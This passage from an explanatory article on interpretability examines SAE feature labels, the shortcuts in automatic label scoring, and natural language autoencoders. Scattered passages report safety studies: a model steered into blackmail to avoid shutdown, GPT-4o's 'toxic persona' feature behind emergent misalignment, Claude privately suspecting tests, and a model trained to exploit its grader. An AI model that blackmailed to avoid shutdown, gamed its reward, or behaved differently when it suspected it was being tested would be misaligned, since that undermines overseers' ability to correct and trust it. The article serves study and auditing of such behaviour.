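The effect may be partly due to how much was subtracted. Subtracting only the philosophy feature, at about twice the strength, produced one placeholder answer in 90, and the uncertainty range for that rate slightly overlaps the range for subtracting all three. In Llama, subtracting one feature at matched strength reduced the variety of words about as much as subtracting three.

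### Two features for "green"

Two features can also have nearly identical top examples but different functions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features that respond when a model reads "What is the color of grass?" Both fire on the word "green", have top examples from computer code about the colour, and directly promote words for green. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but has features that can contribute to several later layers.

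When the team suppressed one of them, Feature B, the model answered "Red". When they suppressed Feature A, it still answered "Green". To find out why, they looked at which later features each one feeds. Feature A connects to features that predict the digits of colour codes such as "#6dbe5b". Feature B connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green".

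If this explanation is right and Feature A is about the numerical code for green, suppressing it should matter when someone asks for that code. The team asked "What is the hex value of green?", and suppressing Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Correctly predicting this new case supports the label more strongly than explaining the case that inspired it.

The team then tested whether such connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, where only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one. The score is

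$$\frac{\text{rank given to the right feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

so 0 is perfect, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and the words the feature directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Examples and the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

With five features to choose from, a score of 0.457 means the right one ranked 2.8 on average, compared with 3 for guessing and 2.4 with all the information. The top examples therefore barely improved on guessing here, and the later connections helped modestly. Anthropic chose these ten groups because their features look alike, which makes them unusually hard, so the results don't show how well top examples work for ordinary features. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

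A safety test shows why the difference could matter. The team tested several features related to "desperation" in a scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the features fed into later features about acting on desperation, while the others fed into features about discussing it. Steering with that one feature made the model resort to blackmail, while steering with the others had no effect. A monitor based only on the label "desperation" could easily have tracked the wrong feature.

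Tracing connections still requires someone to describe the later features, and those descriptions can go wrong in the same ways as other labels.

### Describing a feature by its effects

If inputs are a poor guide to effects, a label could describe the effects instead, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues proposed in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). According to Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, Gur-Arieh's team derived descriptions from what features do to the output, and found that descriptions based on inputs fail to capture those effects.

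The simplest way to read off an effect is to skip the later layers. The model has an output vector *u* for each token in its vocabulary, and it scores a token by multiplying that vector with its final activations. Steering with strength *c* therefore changes the score of token *v* directly by about

$$c\;\hat{w}\cdot u_v$$

if the final normalisation is left out. The tokens with the largest values are the ones that the feature most directly promotes.

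The promoted words sometimes make sense. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) lists "killing", "attackers" and "executions" among the top tokens for a GPT-4o feature whose top examples contain toxic speech. But for another feature, which the paper labels "sarcastic advice", the list includes "align", "preferably" and "mission", which don't suggest sarcasm. The calculation ignores everything the later layers do, and these features come from the middle of the model. That may also be why promoted words added so little in the test with similar-looking features.

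Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features*, gave each feature one score for its inputs and another for its outputs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that features rarely scored well on both. Hoang and colleagues describe the two groups as *input features*, which mainly capture patterns in the model's input, and *output features*, which affect its output in ways people can understand. Someone who searches a dictionary for the clearest label may therefore choose a feature that detects a pattern well but does little when steered, and miss the feature that would produce the desired change.

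An output-based description has the opposite weakness, because it may be right about what the model writes under steering without indicating when the feature fires on its own. It also depends on the steering strength and prompts the researcher chose, as the disclaimer feature shows. To describe both when a feature fires and how it affects the output, researchers need evidence from the inputs that activate it as well as from steering.

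### Where inputs and effects agree

The strongest evidence that a label can predict what a feature does to the output comes from a feature that Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in GPT-4o. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. For example, after training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

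They looked for the features behind this change in four steps:

1. They compared each feature's average activation before and after the training, and kept 1,000 of the 2.1 million features as candidates.
2. They steered the original model with each candidate to see which ones caused misaligned answers.
3. They selected the ten with the strongest effect, keeping the steering weak enough that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.
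4. They read the top examples of these ten and labeled them.

Adding one of the ten, called the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the ordinary test still detected no misalignment.

The researchers chose the feature for its steering effect and wrote the label afterwards, so the steering results alone can't confirm the label. The agreement between the feature's inputs and its effects is better evidence. Its top examples were quotations from morally questionable characters, and it responded strongly to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving the model a character to play. The selection method didn't guarantee either finding, and both fit the steering result, in which the model answered in the style of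 a comically evil character.

The exact label is still uncertain. Steering with the feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, so "bad answers" would be too broad. "Toxic speech" might fit the effects about as well as "toxic persona", which implies a whole simulated character. The researchers have other evidence for a persona, since some misaligned reasoning models mention a "bad boy persona" or something similar in their reasoning.

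A feature's label can easily fail to match its effect on the output. Among the ten features that most strongly steer GPT-4o toward misalignment, two others are labeled "mixed-genre textual corpus" and "English first-person reflective prose and dialogue". Nobody could have predicted their effect from those labels.

Results across many interventions look less impressive than results for the best single feature. In a test on a driving model, 61% of interventions had the expected sign, with a correlation of r = 0.172. Guessing would get about 50% right if both signs were equally common, and a correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the variation. The right sign is also weak support for any particular label, because "pedestrian", "red light" and "obstacle" would all predict that a car slows down.

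Better labels can make steering much more effective than it was in earlier tests. AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at making a model include a given concept in its answers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought that poorly chosen and poorly labeled features might explain this result. They replaced labels written by a language model with tags that people had put on their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law.

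For each feature in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired and tested how well this predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags, dropped features that scored low on Arad and colleagues' output measure, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered with those features while the model followed ordinary instructions. A GPT-4o model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept.

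On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning used as a reference. They did much better than 100 random features with their published labels, but not as well as telling the model in the prompt to include the concept. When the researchers dropped the output measure and chose features only by how well their inputs matched a tag, the results were only modestly worse.

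That last finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that features rarely score well on both input and output. One possible explanation is that the pipeline keeps only the best matches from a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and that these matches are for broad topics. A feature that fires throughout posts about baseball could well make a model write about baseball. For a feature that represents a grammatical pattern or one step in a calculation, there is no such obvious link between the text that activates it and its effect on the output.

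Better labels explain only part of the improvement. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original published labels, so some of the gain came from choosing features that are easier to steer with. The researchers also picked the best strength for each feature separately, so a good score means that the concept appears at one strength, not necessarily at others.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering can confirm a feature's true label, because steering is a causal experiment and doesn't depend on the quirks of one dataset. Successful steering does rule out that the feature and the tag just happened to occur together in forum posts. But if steering with a feature makes a model write about a baseball game, the labels "baseball", "Major League Baseball" and "American sports" would all pass this test. To choose between them, a researcher would need prompts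 on which the three labels predict different answers, like the question about the hex code for the two "green" features.

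## Do automatic scores show that a label is right?

Designing prompts that tell "baseball" apart from "American sports" takes a person some thought, and nobody can do it for every feature in a large dictionary. Most labels therefore get only an automatic score from a second language model. Several studies since 2025 give reasons to doubt two conclusions that researchers tend to draw from a high score: that the label is right, and that the SAE has found a meaningful part of the model. One of these studies also offers good evidence that labels contain real information.

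### Detection and fuzzing

In both detection and fuzzing, the scorer gives yes-or-no answers. For detection, it receives a label and a passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. For fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Paulo and colleagues, who introduced both tests, give a fuzzing example with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." The right answer is yes only if every marked token fits the label. It is yes for a passage that mentions the Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski, with "tight end" marked. It is no for "You should know this about offensive line coaches: they are large, demanding men", with "about" and "men" marked. A detection item would show the Gronkowski passage without marks and ask whether the feature fires on it.

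Researchers often grade the answers by balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of activating examples answered "yes"} + \text{share of other examples answered "no"})$$

Balanced accuracy gives activating and non-activating examples equal weight, however many there are of each. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features and their labels, stores fuzzing tests with 20 activating examples and five others. A scorer that always answers yes gets 80% of these right, but its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. Some papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that the scorer rates yes as more likely for a random activating example than for a random non-activating one. Again, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

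The non-activating examples usually come from random text, which rarely exposes a label that is too broad, such as the one for the invented "2000 and 2001" neuron. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds as many as 50 harder examples per feature, where the feature doesn't fire but another feature with a similar direction does. Its two language models also test each other's labels rather than their own.

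### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of the same models with random weights. The first version replaced all the weights with noise that had the same average and spread, the second did this but kept the trained token embeddings, and the third used the weights Pythia had before training. The team sampled 100 features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and run the fuzzing test.

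In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the AUROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that used the trained model but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared scored close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer models had found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

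A random network can have features that are easy to label because the same word still enters it as the same list of numbers each time. Suppose the input *x* is a sum of a few items, with strengths *z* and directions *D*, so that *x* = *Dz*. If a layer multiplies this by any matrix *W*, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

which is a sum of the same items, with the same strengths, in new directions. An SAE may then be able to recover those items although nobody trained *W*. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in the team's small experiments random layers with such steps kept the input's structure and sometimes made it look even sparser. The paper leaves open which of these effects matters most in full-sized models.

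Many of the resulting features fire on a single word. One feature in a random version of the largest model fires on "tasks", in texts on subjects as different as cryptocurrency rewards and mitochondria. Its label begins "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished", which is roughly true. But this network can't complete a sentence and has no learned concept of a task.

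So a label can be true of a feature without showing what the model has learned to compute. The label describes a match between text and activations, and the text alone can produce that match. A feature that fires on "tasks" in the middle of a trained model would get the same label and probably a similar score. The model might use that feature to plan an answer, or the feature might only reflect the input word. Only an experiment that measures the effect on the output, such as removing the feature, can distinguish these cases.

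The random network arguably does compute something, since it passes along the identity of each word, and the label describes that correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this as a possible reading. If it's right, the fuzzing score is fine but isn't evidence of learning. They conclude that high average scores don't by themselves guarantee that an SAE has recovered learned, computationally relevant features. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

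They did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. If *p<sub>v</sub>* is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *v*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

The entropy of a feature's activations across tokens is 0 bits if the feature fires on one token and 3 bits if it fires equally on eight. Features in the random models tended to have low entropy at every depth, while in the trained models entropy rose toward the later layers. Some features in the trained models fired on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. In the random models, labels generally scored worse the more tokens a feature fired on. A good score for a feature that responds to many different tokens is therefore better evidence of something learned than the same score for one that responds to a single token.

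### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the feature directions are random and never change.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions start out random and can move only slightly. Their cosine similarity to the starting direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, has to stay at 0.8 or above.
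- With a *frozen encoder*, random weights fix which inputs activate a feature, and training can adjust only the threshold and the decoder.

For 200 random features from each SAE, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label from up to 15 of the strongest examples. A second copy then judged 50 activating and 50 random passages. In the paper's main comparison, the random baselines scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. In its detailed results, the soft-frozen version of one common design scored 0.88 and the ordinary version scored 0.90.

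This sounds worse for labels than it is, because the soft-frozen dictionary can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$$

to any direction at right angles to the start. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma-2-2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 is a large move toward a useful direction. The encoder also learns freely, and the encoder determines when a feature fires, which is what the label describes. The frozen encoder is the more relevant handicap here, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

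The label score therefore depends very little on whether the decoder directions stay near random values, and much more on whether the encoder has learned when to fire. The soft-frozen SAEs also did as well as ordinary ones (0.73 against 0.72) in a test that edits facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there. So a good label and a successful edit together don't prove that the SAE has found the model's own directions. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

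### Scoring without the label

Both controls depend on the scorer using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a scorer can infer the answer from much of the test data without the label.

Neuronpedia's stored tests for an SAE on GPT-2 small cut each activating example to a 17-token window around the feature's strongest activation. The peak therefore usually falls on the ninth token, the centre of the window, as it did in 91.3% of the activating examples for 500 random features. The marks in these examples almost always include the centre. In the non-activating examples, the program picks the positions to mark with a random number generator that restarts from the same seed each time, and these marks almost never include the centre.

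One can therefore answer yes whenever the ninth token carries a mark, without using the label or the words of the passage. Over 1,001 stored runs, this simple rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language-model scorers on the same items.

The number of marks is also a clue. Activating examples have 1.9 marks on average and the others have 3.6, because the program uses a stricter threshold to mark activating examples than to decide how many marks the others get. A rule based on that number alone reached 0.969.

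Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. If the marks in the non-activating examples were actually placed at random, about a fifth of those examples would have a marked centre by chance. The centre rule would then score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be significant (p = 0.16). The counting rule doesn't have this problem because it uses only the number of marks, which can be computed from the stored activations. Some shortcut therefore exists even if the reconstructed positions are wrong.

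The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's program for writing and scoring labels, no longer centres the peak by default, but it marks the same position in every non-activating example. On items that Chen built with its code, a rule based on that position scored 0.978. The program also resets its random number generator before choosing test examples, so ten of the 50 activating test examples for each feature had already gone to the explainer and were not held out. The SAEBench tests use detection, which has no marks to exploit.

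Chen also works out how well any rule based only on the marks could do. Its balanced accuracy can't exceed

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+d)$$

where *d* measures how far apart the marking patterns of the two kinds of example are, from 0 for identical patterns to 1 for patterns that never overlap. Copying the marks of a random activating example onto each non-activating one would bring *d* to 0 and such rules down to chance. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build or test it.

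The older simulation score has a different weakness, which is that a predictor can raise its score by knowing which passages activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them matter. OpenAI's files for each GPT-2 XL neuron list the five passages with the strongest activations first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, against 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. Chen thought of the rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it never saw the order of the passages.

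The correlation *r* splits into two parts:

$$r = \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \eta\,\hat{\eta}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here *r*<sub>within</sub> is the correlation within passages and *r*<sub>between</sub> is the correlation between the passages' averages. *η*² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and *η̂*² is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that gave only each passage's true average would score exactly *η*. On the 400 neurons that is 0.288, nearly twice GPT-4's result. Checking whether a label picks out the right words therefore requires looking at the first, within-passage part separately.

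### Do the shortcuts change the results?

The language models scored well below the simple rules, so they can't have been using the shortcuts consistently. Chen looked at the few items where checking for a mark at the centre gives the wrong answer, 16 for each of three scorers. The scorers accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating examples with an unmarked centre and rejected all five non-activating examples with a marked one. This is consistent with ignoring the position of the marks, but 16 items are too few to be sure. The scorers' accuracy tended to be higher where the counting rule's was higher (rank correlations of about 0.3), so they may have made some use of the number of marks.

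A preregistered test checked whether the centring changes which features score best. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, gave 49 features simulation scores twice, once on Neuronpedia's centred snippets and once on passages of ordinary web text cut so that the peak could fall anywhere. If the centring had determined the ranking, the snippet scores should have followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed Jev's scores on ordinary text. Their rank correlation was 0.51 with the centre rule's scores and 0.73 with the ordinary-text scores, so the test didn't show that the centring reorders features.

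Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the snippets to 0.331 on ordinary text, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. The ordinary passages were also longer and included a larger share of random text, which could explain part of the drop. The ranking result comes from one scorer and one SAE, and Chen had no known case of reordering to check whether the test would detect one.

The same passages are the evidence for labels. When Chen gave Jev the label of a different feature, its average score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Any shortcut that doesn't depend on the label would help equally with a right or wrong label, so nearly all of the score must come from the label's content. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of the 0.331) came from predicting the right tokens within a passage.

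A correlation of 0.331 is still modest and corresponds to about 11% of the variation in the activations. Poor labels may not be the only reason, since the same labels scored much lower with the Llama model. Two other open models that, like Jev, choose among fixed answers did no better with the real labels than with shuffled ones. A low score can therefore come from a poor label or a poor scorer.

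Training a scorer on centred data makes the problem worse. Chen trained a small model on the stored snippets to predict which tokens activate a feature. It scored 0.526 on new features, while the same model trained without any labels scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On ordinary text, the model trained with labels scored only 0.193.

### The same feature under different settings

Even without shortcuts, a score is useful for choosing features only if the same feature gets a similar score the next time. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this on roughly 250 features per experiment from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one setting at a time and measured the intraclass correlation,

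$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where the first variance is between features and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. By the usual convention, 0.75 or more is good and anything below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the differences between features are no larger than the noise. In the table, the first number in each pair is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

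| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable of the three scoring methods overall. Rewording a label without changing its meaning barely affected the simulation and detection scores, but it reordered the fuzzing scores. Drawing different examples from the same collection of text made all three methods unreliable. This last result is the most worrying because the draw is random and most researchers draw only once.

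Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, even though individual features moved up and down the ranking. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random sets would. Someone who picks the top ten features for closer study may therefore be choosing more or less at random.

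Changes between collections of text are easier to defend, since a feature for programming code could reasonably score differently on Wikipedia. But the top ten by simulation score also differed between two collections of general web text, where a difference in subject matter is a much less convincing explanation.

These choices also affect comparisons between papers. In the simulation scores for Pythia, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the total variance and SAE design for less than 7%. A paper may therefore report a better score for a new SAE design only because it drew different examples.

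The ICC can be low because scores vary widely, or because the features' true scores are nearly equal, even if each score changes only a little. Either way, someone who chooses features by rank can't rely on the ranking. The study by Van der Ben and colleagues is also limited to one scorer and one layer per model.

### Repeatable averages and similar SAEs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the SAEBench tests, including its label score. Five runs on the same Gemma SAE with different random seeds gave an average label score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. This stability is compatible with the previous result because Chanin's figure is an average over many features, so variations in individual features' scores largely cancel out.

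Chanin estimates that two single runs must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations, or 0.016 here, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Korznikov and colleagues found a slightly larger gap, 0.02 to 0.03, between handicapped and ordinary SAEs. But the threshold comes from a different SAE, so it is only a rough guide.

Even a repeatable average label score may not separate better SAEs from worse ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and found that only seven of 34 measures differed more between variants than chance would explain. The label score wasn't one of them. The four designs in the earlier comparison of fixes for absorption also got about the same label score.

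Chanin's audit also couldn't check whether SAEs with higher label scores have better features. It tested other measures on artificial activations whose true features were known, but these contain no English text for a language model to label.

Some of the other measures failed that check. One, called spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute, such as a doctor's gender, and tests whether deleting the SAE features for that attribute removes the bias. It gave a perfect dictionary of the true features a lower score than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. At its largest setting, its scores also fell as the SAEs trained. The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets and trains small classifiers on a few features at a time to test how well they pick out a known concept. It doesn't use the features' labels.

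## Do free-text descriptions of activations avoid the problem?

A label describes one feature, but an activation usually contains many features at once. Several teams have therefore trained language models to read a whole activation and describe it in sentences. Anthropic published one such method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. It needs no dictionary of features and no top-activating examples, so it avoids some of the ways labels go wrong. But its descriptions contain many false details, and its training does little to remove them.

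### Two models and a round trip

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into English, then tries to rebuild the activation from the English alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use copies of the model under study for both steps.

The first copy is the describer, or activation verbalizer. It receives a fixed prompt to explain a vector, with the activation inserted where one token's embedding would normally go, and outputs four or five short snippets of text. The second copy is the rebuilder, or activation reconstructor, which receives only those snippets. It keeps the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. A learned linear map then turns the rebuilder's own activation on the last token into an estimate of the original.

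Training has two stages:

1. *Warm start.* A describer that has never met an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. The team therefore showed Claude Opus 4.5 passages cut off at random points and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the describer to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the cut, and the rebuilder to produce the activation from the summary.
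2. *Joint training.* The describer writes descriptions of new activations, and the rebuilder turns each one into a guess. The closer the guess, the higher the describer's reward. The rebuilder learns from the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the describer's writing close to its style after the warm start.

In the first stage, Claude saw only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are guesses about the model's state. In the second stage, nobody checks whether a description is true.

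The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average activation, then

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where 𝔼 means the average over many activations. A rebuilder that ignores the description and always returns the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If always returning the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the rebuilder's guesses give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

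### What Anthropic found with it

A free-text description can mention several things and relate them to each other, using as many ordinary words as necessary instead of one label or a newly invented word. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. It's hard to see which feature a researcher would have looked up to get that idea.

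Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs that Claude suspected, but did not say, that it was being tested. In a blackmail test, for example, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Descriptions showed such signs in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, 26% from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% from ordinary conversations.

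These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often Claude believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test, so a different number of tokens would give a different rate. In the blackmail test, Claude openly mentioned its suspicion in more transcripts than the method flagged, probably because the sample often missed the relevant passage.

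Anthropic also gave NLAs to an AI agent that had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, which is still low for an audit but higher than the rate of less than 3% for agents with other tools. SAE features pointed to individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not to the motive that connected them.

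Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions sometimes quote sentences that aren't in the text, and that themes are more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean royal records, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentions. The team therefore gives more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, and checks important findings by other methods. Each NLA also reads only one layer, and in the hidden-motive test, descriptions from an NLA for a later layer didn't mention the motive at all. The describer writes about 500 tokens per activation, so it is impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

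### "Recipe" and "poem"

A false description can allow a perfect reconstruction. Suppose a model has only two states at the chosen layer, one when it reads a contract and another when it reads a weather report. The describer always writes "recipe" for the first state and "poem" for the second. The rebuilder trains on these descriptions, so it learns to return the contract state for "recipe" and the weather state for "poem". Every reconstruction is exact and the FVE is 1, although both descriptions are wrong.

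A describer that wrote "contract" and "weather report" would also score 1. That score requires only that different states get different descriptions and that the rebuilder can match each description to its state. The starting point favours the true words, because both models can already use English and the warm start trains them on summaries that are mostly about the right subject. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE went up.

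Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested something close to the recipe-and-poem case. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Claude wrote ordinary summaries for the first NLA and was told to make every statement false in those for the second. A separate Claude model then checked the NLAs' claims against the text.

| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
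|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as the first, although over 99% of its claims were false. Joint training also made the ordinary NLA less accurate.

Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly even while inventing the rest, so the false summaries weren't a completely arbitrary code. The correct last word may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. Zhang and Turner's other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a regular way that the rebuilder can learn, as "recipe" and "poem" do.

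In another test, they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The describer dropped it within the first 12% of joint training. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the rebuilder. Joint training can therefore remove claims that are useless for reconstruction, but a false claim can survive if it helps distinguish one activation from another.

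These results come from one small model and 20,000 documents, and larger models may do better. According to Zhang and Turner, Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is correct about 64% of the time on themes, 28% on named people and things, and 24% on details. Its descriptions are more accurate than those of the small model's NLA, even though its reconstruction is worse, with an FVE of 0.61.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But these tests might not catch a false description, because a rebuilder that has learned to associate "recipe" with the contract state may well respond the same way to "cooking instructions".

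### More useful and less accurate

Lek, Xia and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and measured the usefulness and accuracy of their descriptions separately. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), they found that joint training made the descriptions more useful even as it made them less accurate.

To measure usefulness, they gave a language model the description without the original text and asked it questions about the text, such as its topic or tense. They also asked it which of ten continuations was the real one, and whether the model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. To measure accuracy, they gave a judge both the description and the text. The judge split each description into claims and checked whether the text supported them.

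They also compared each description with one from a closely related text for which the same question had a different answer. If the text is "Alice lent Bob a book" and the question is who lent the book, the related text might be "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only a loan doesn't help answer the question. After the warm start, the correct answer was typically two to three times as probable with the right description as with the wrong one. Within the first few hundred steps of joint training, this ratio rose to between three and eleven.

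Meanwhile, unsupported claims and writing errors became more common. An index combining the two rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models). In the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text. In one example, the text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gives "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". Although these names are wrong, a reader could still learn from the description that the text is about someone's real name.

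The judge checked claims only against the text, so it could have marked a correct claim about what the model was planning as unsupported. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training when it used its own judge and its Claude models, so the increase may not happen in every model.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which can ignore true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, always with length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the rebuilder still has to return a single answer. If it answers "right", the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Without any description, the average error is also 2. In general, the lowest possible error is

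$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu \rVert$$

where *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Left and right average out to zero, so a describer gets no reward for writing "horizontal".

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the rebuilder a copy of the activation with random noise added, which it must remove using the description. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" is enough to pick out "right", so training rewards it. The table compares the two kinds of training on the same models.

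| Model | Training | Correct answers about the text | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing errors per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

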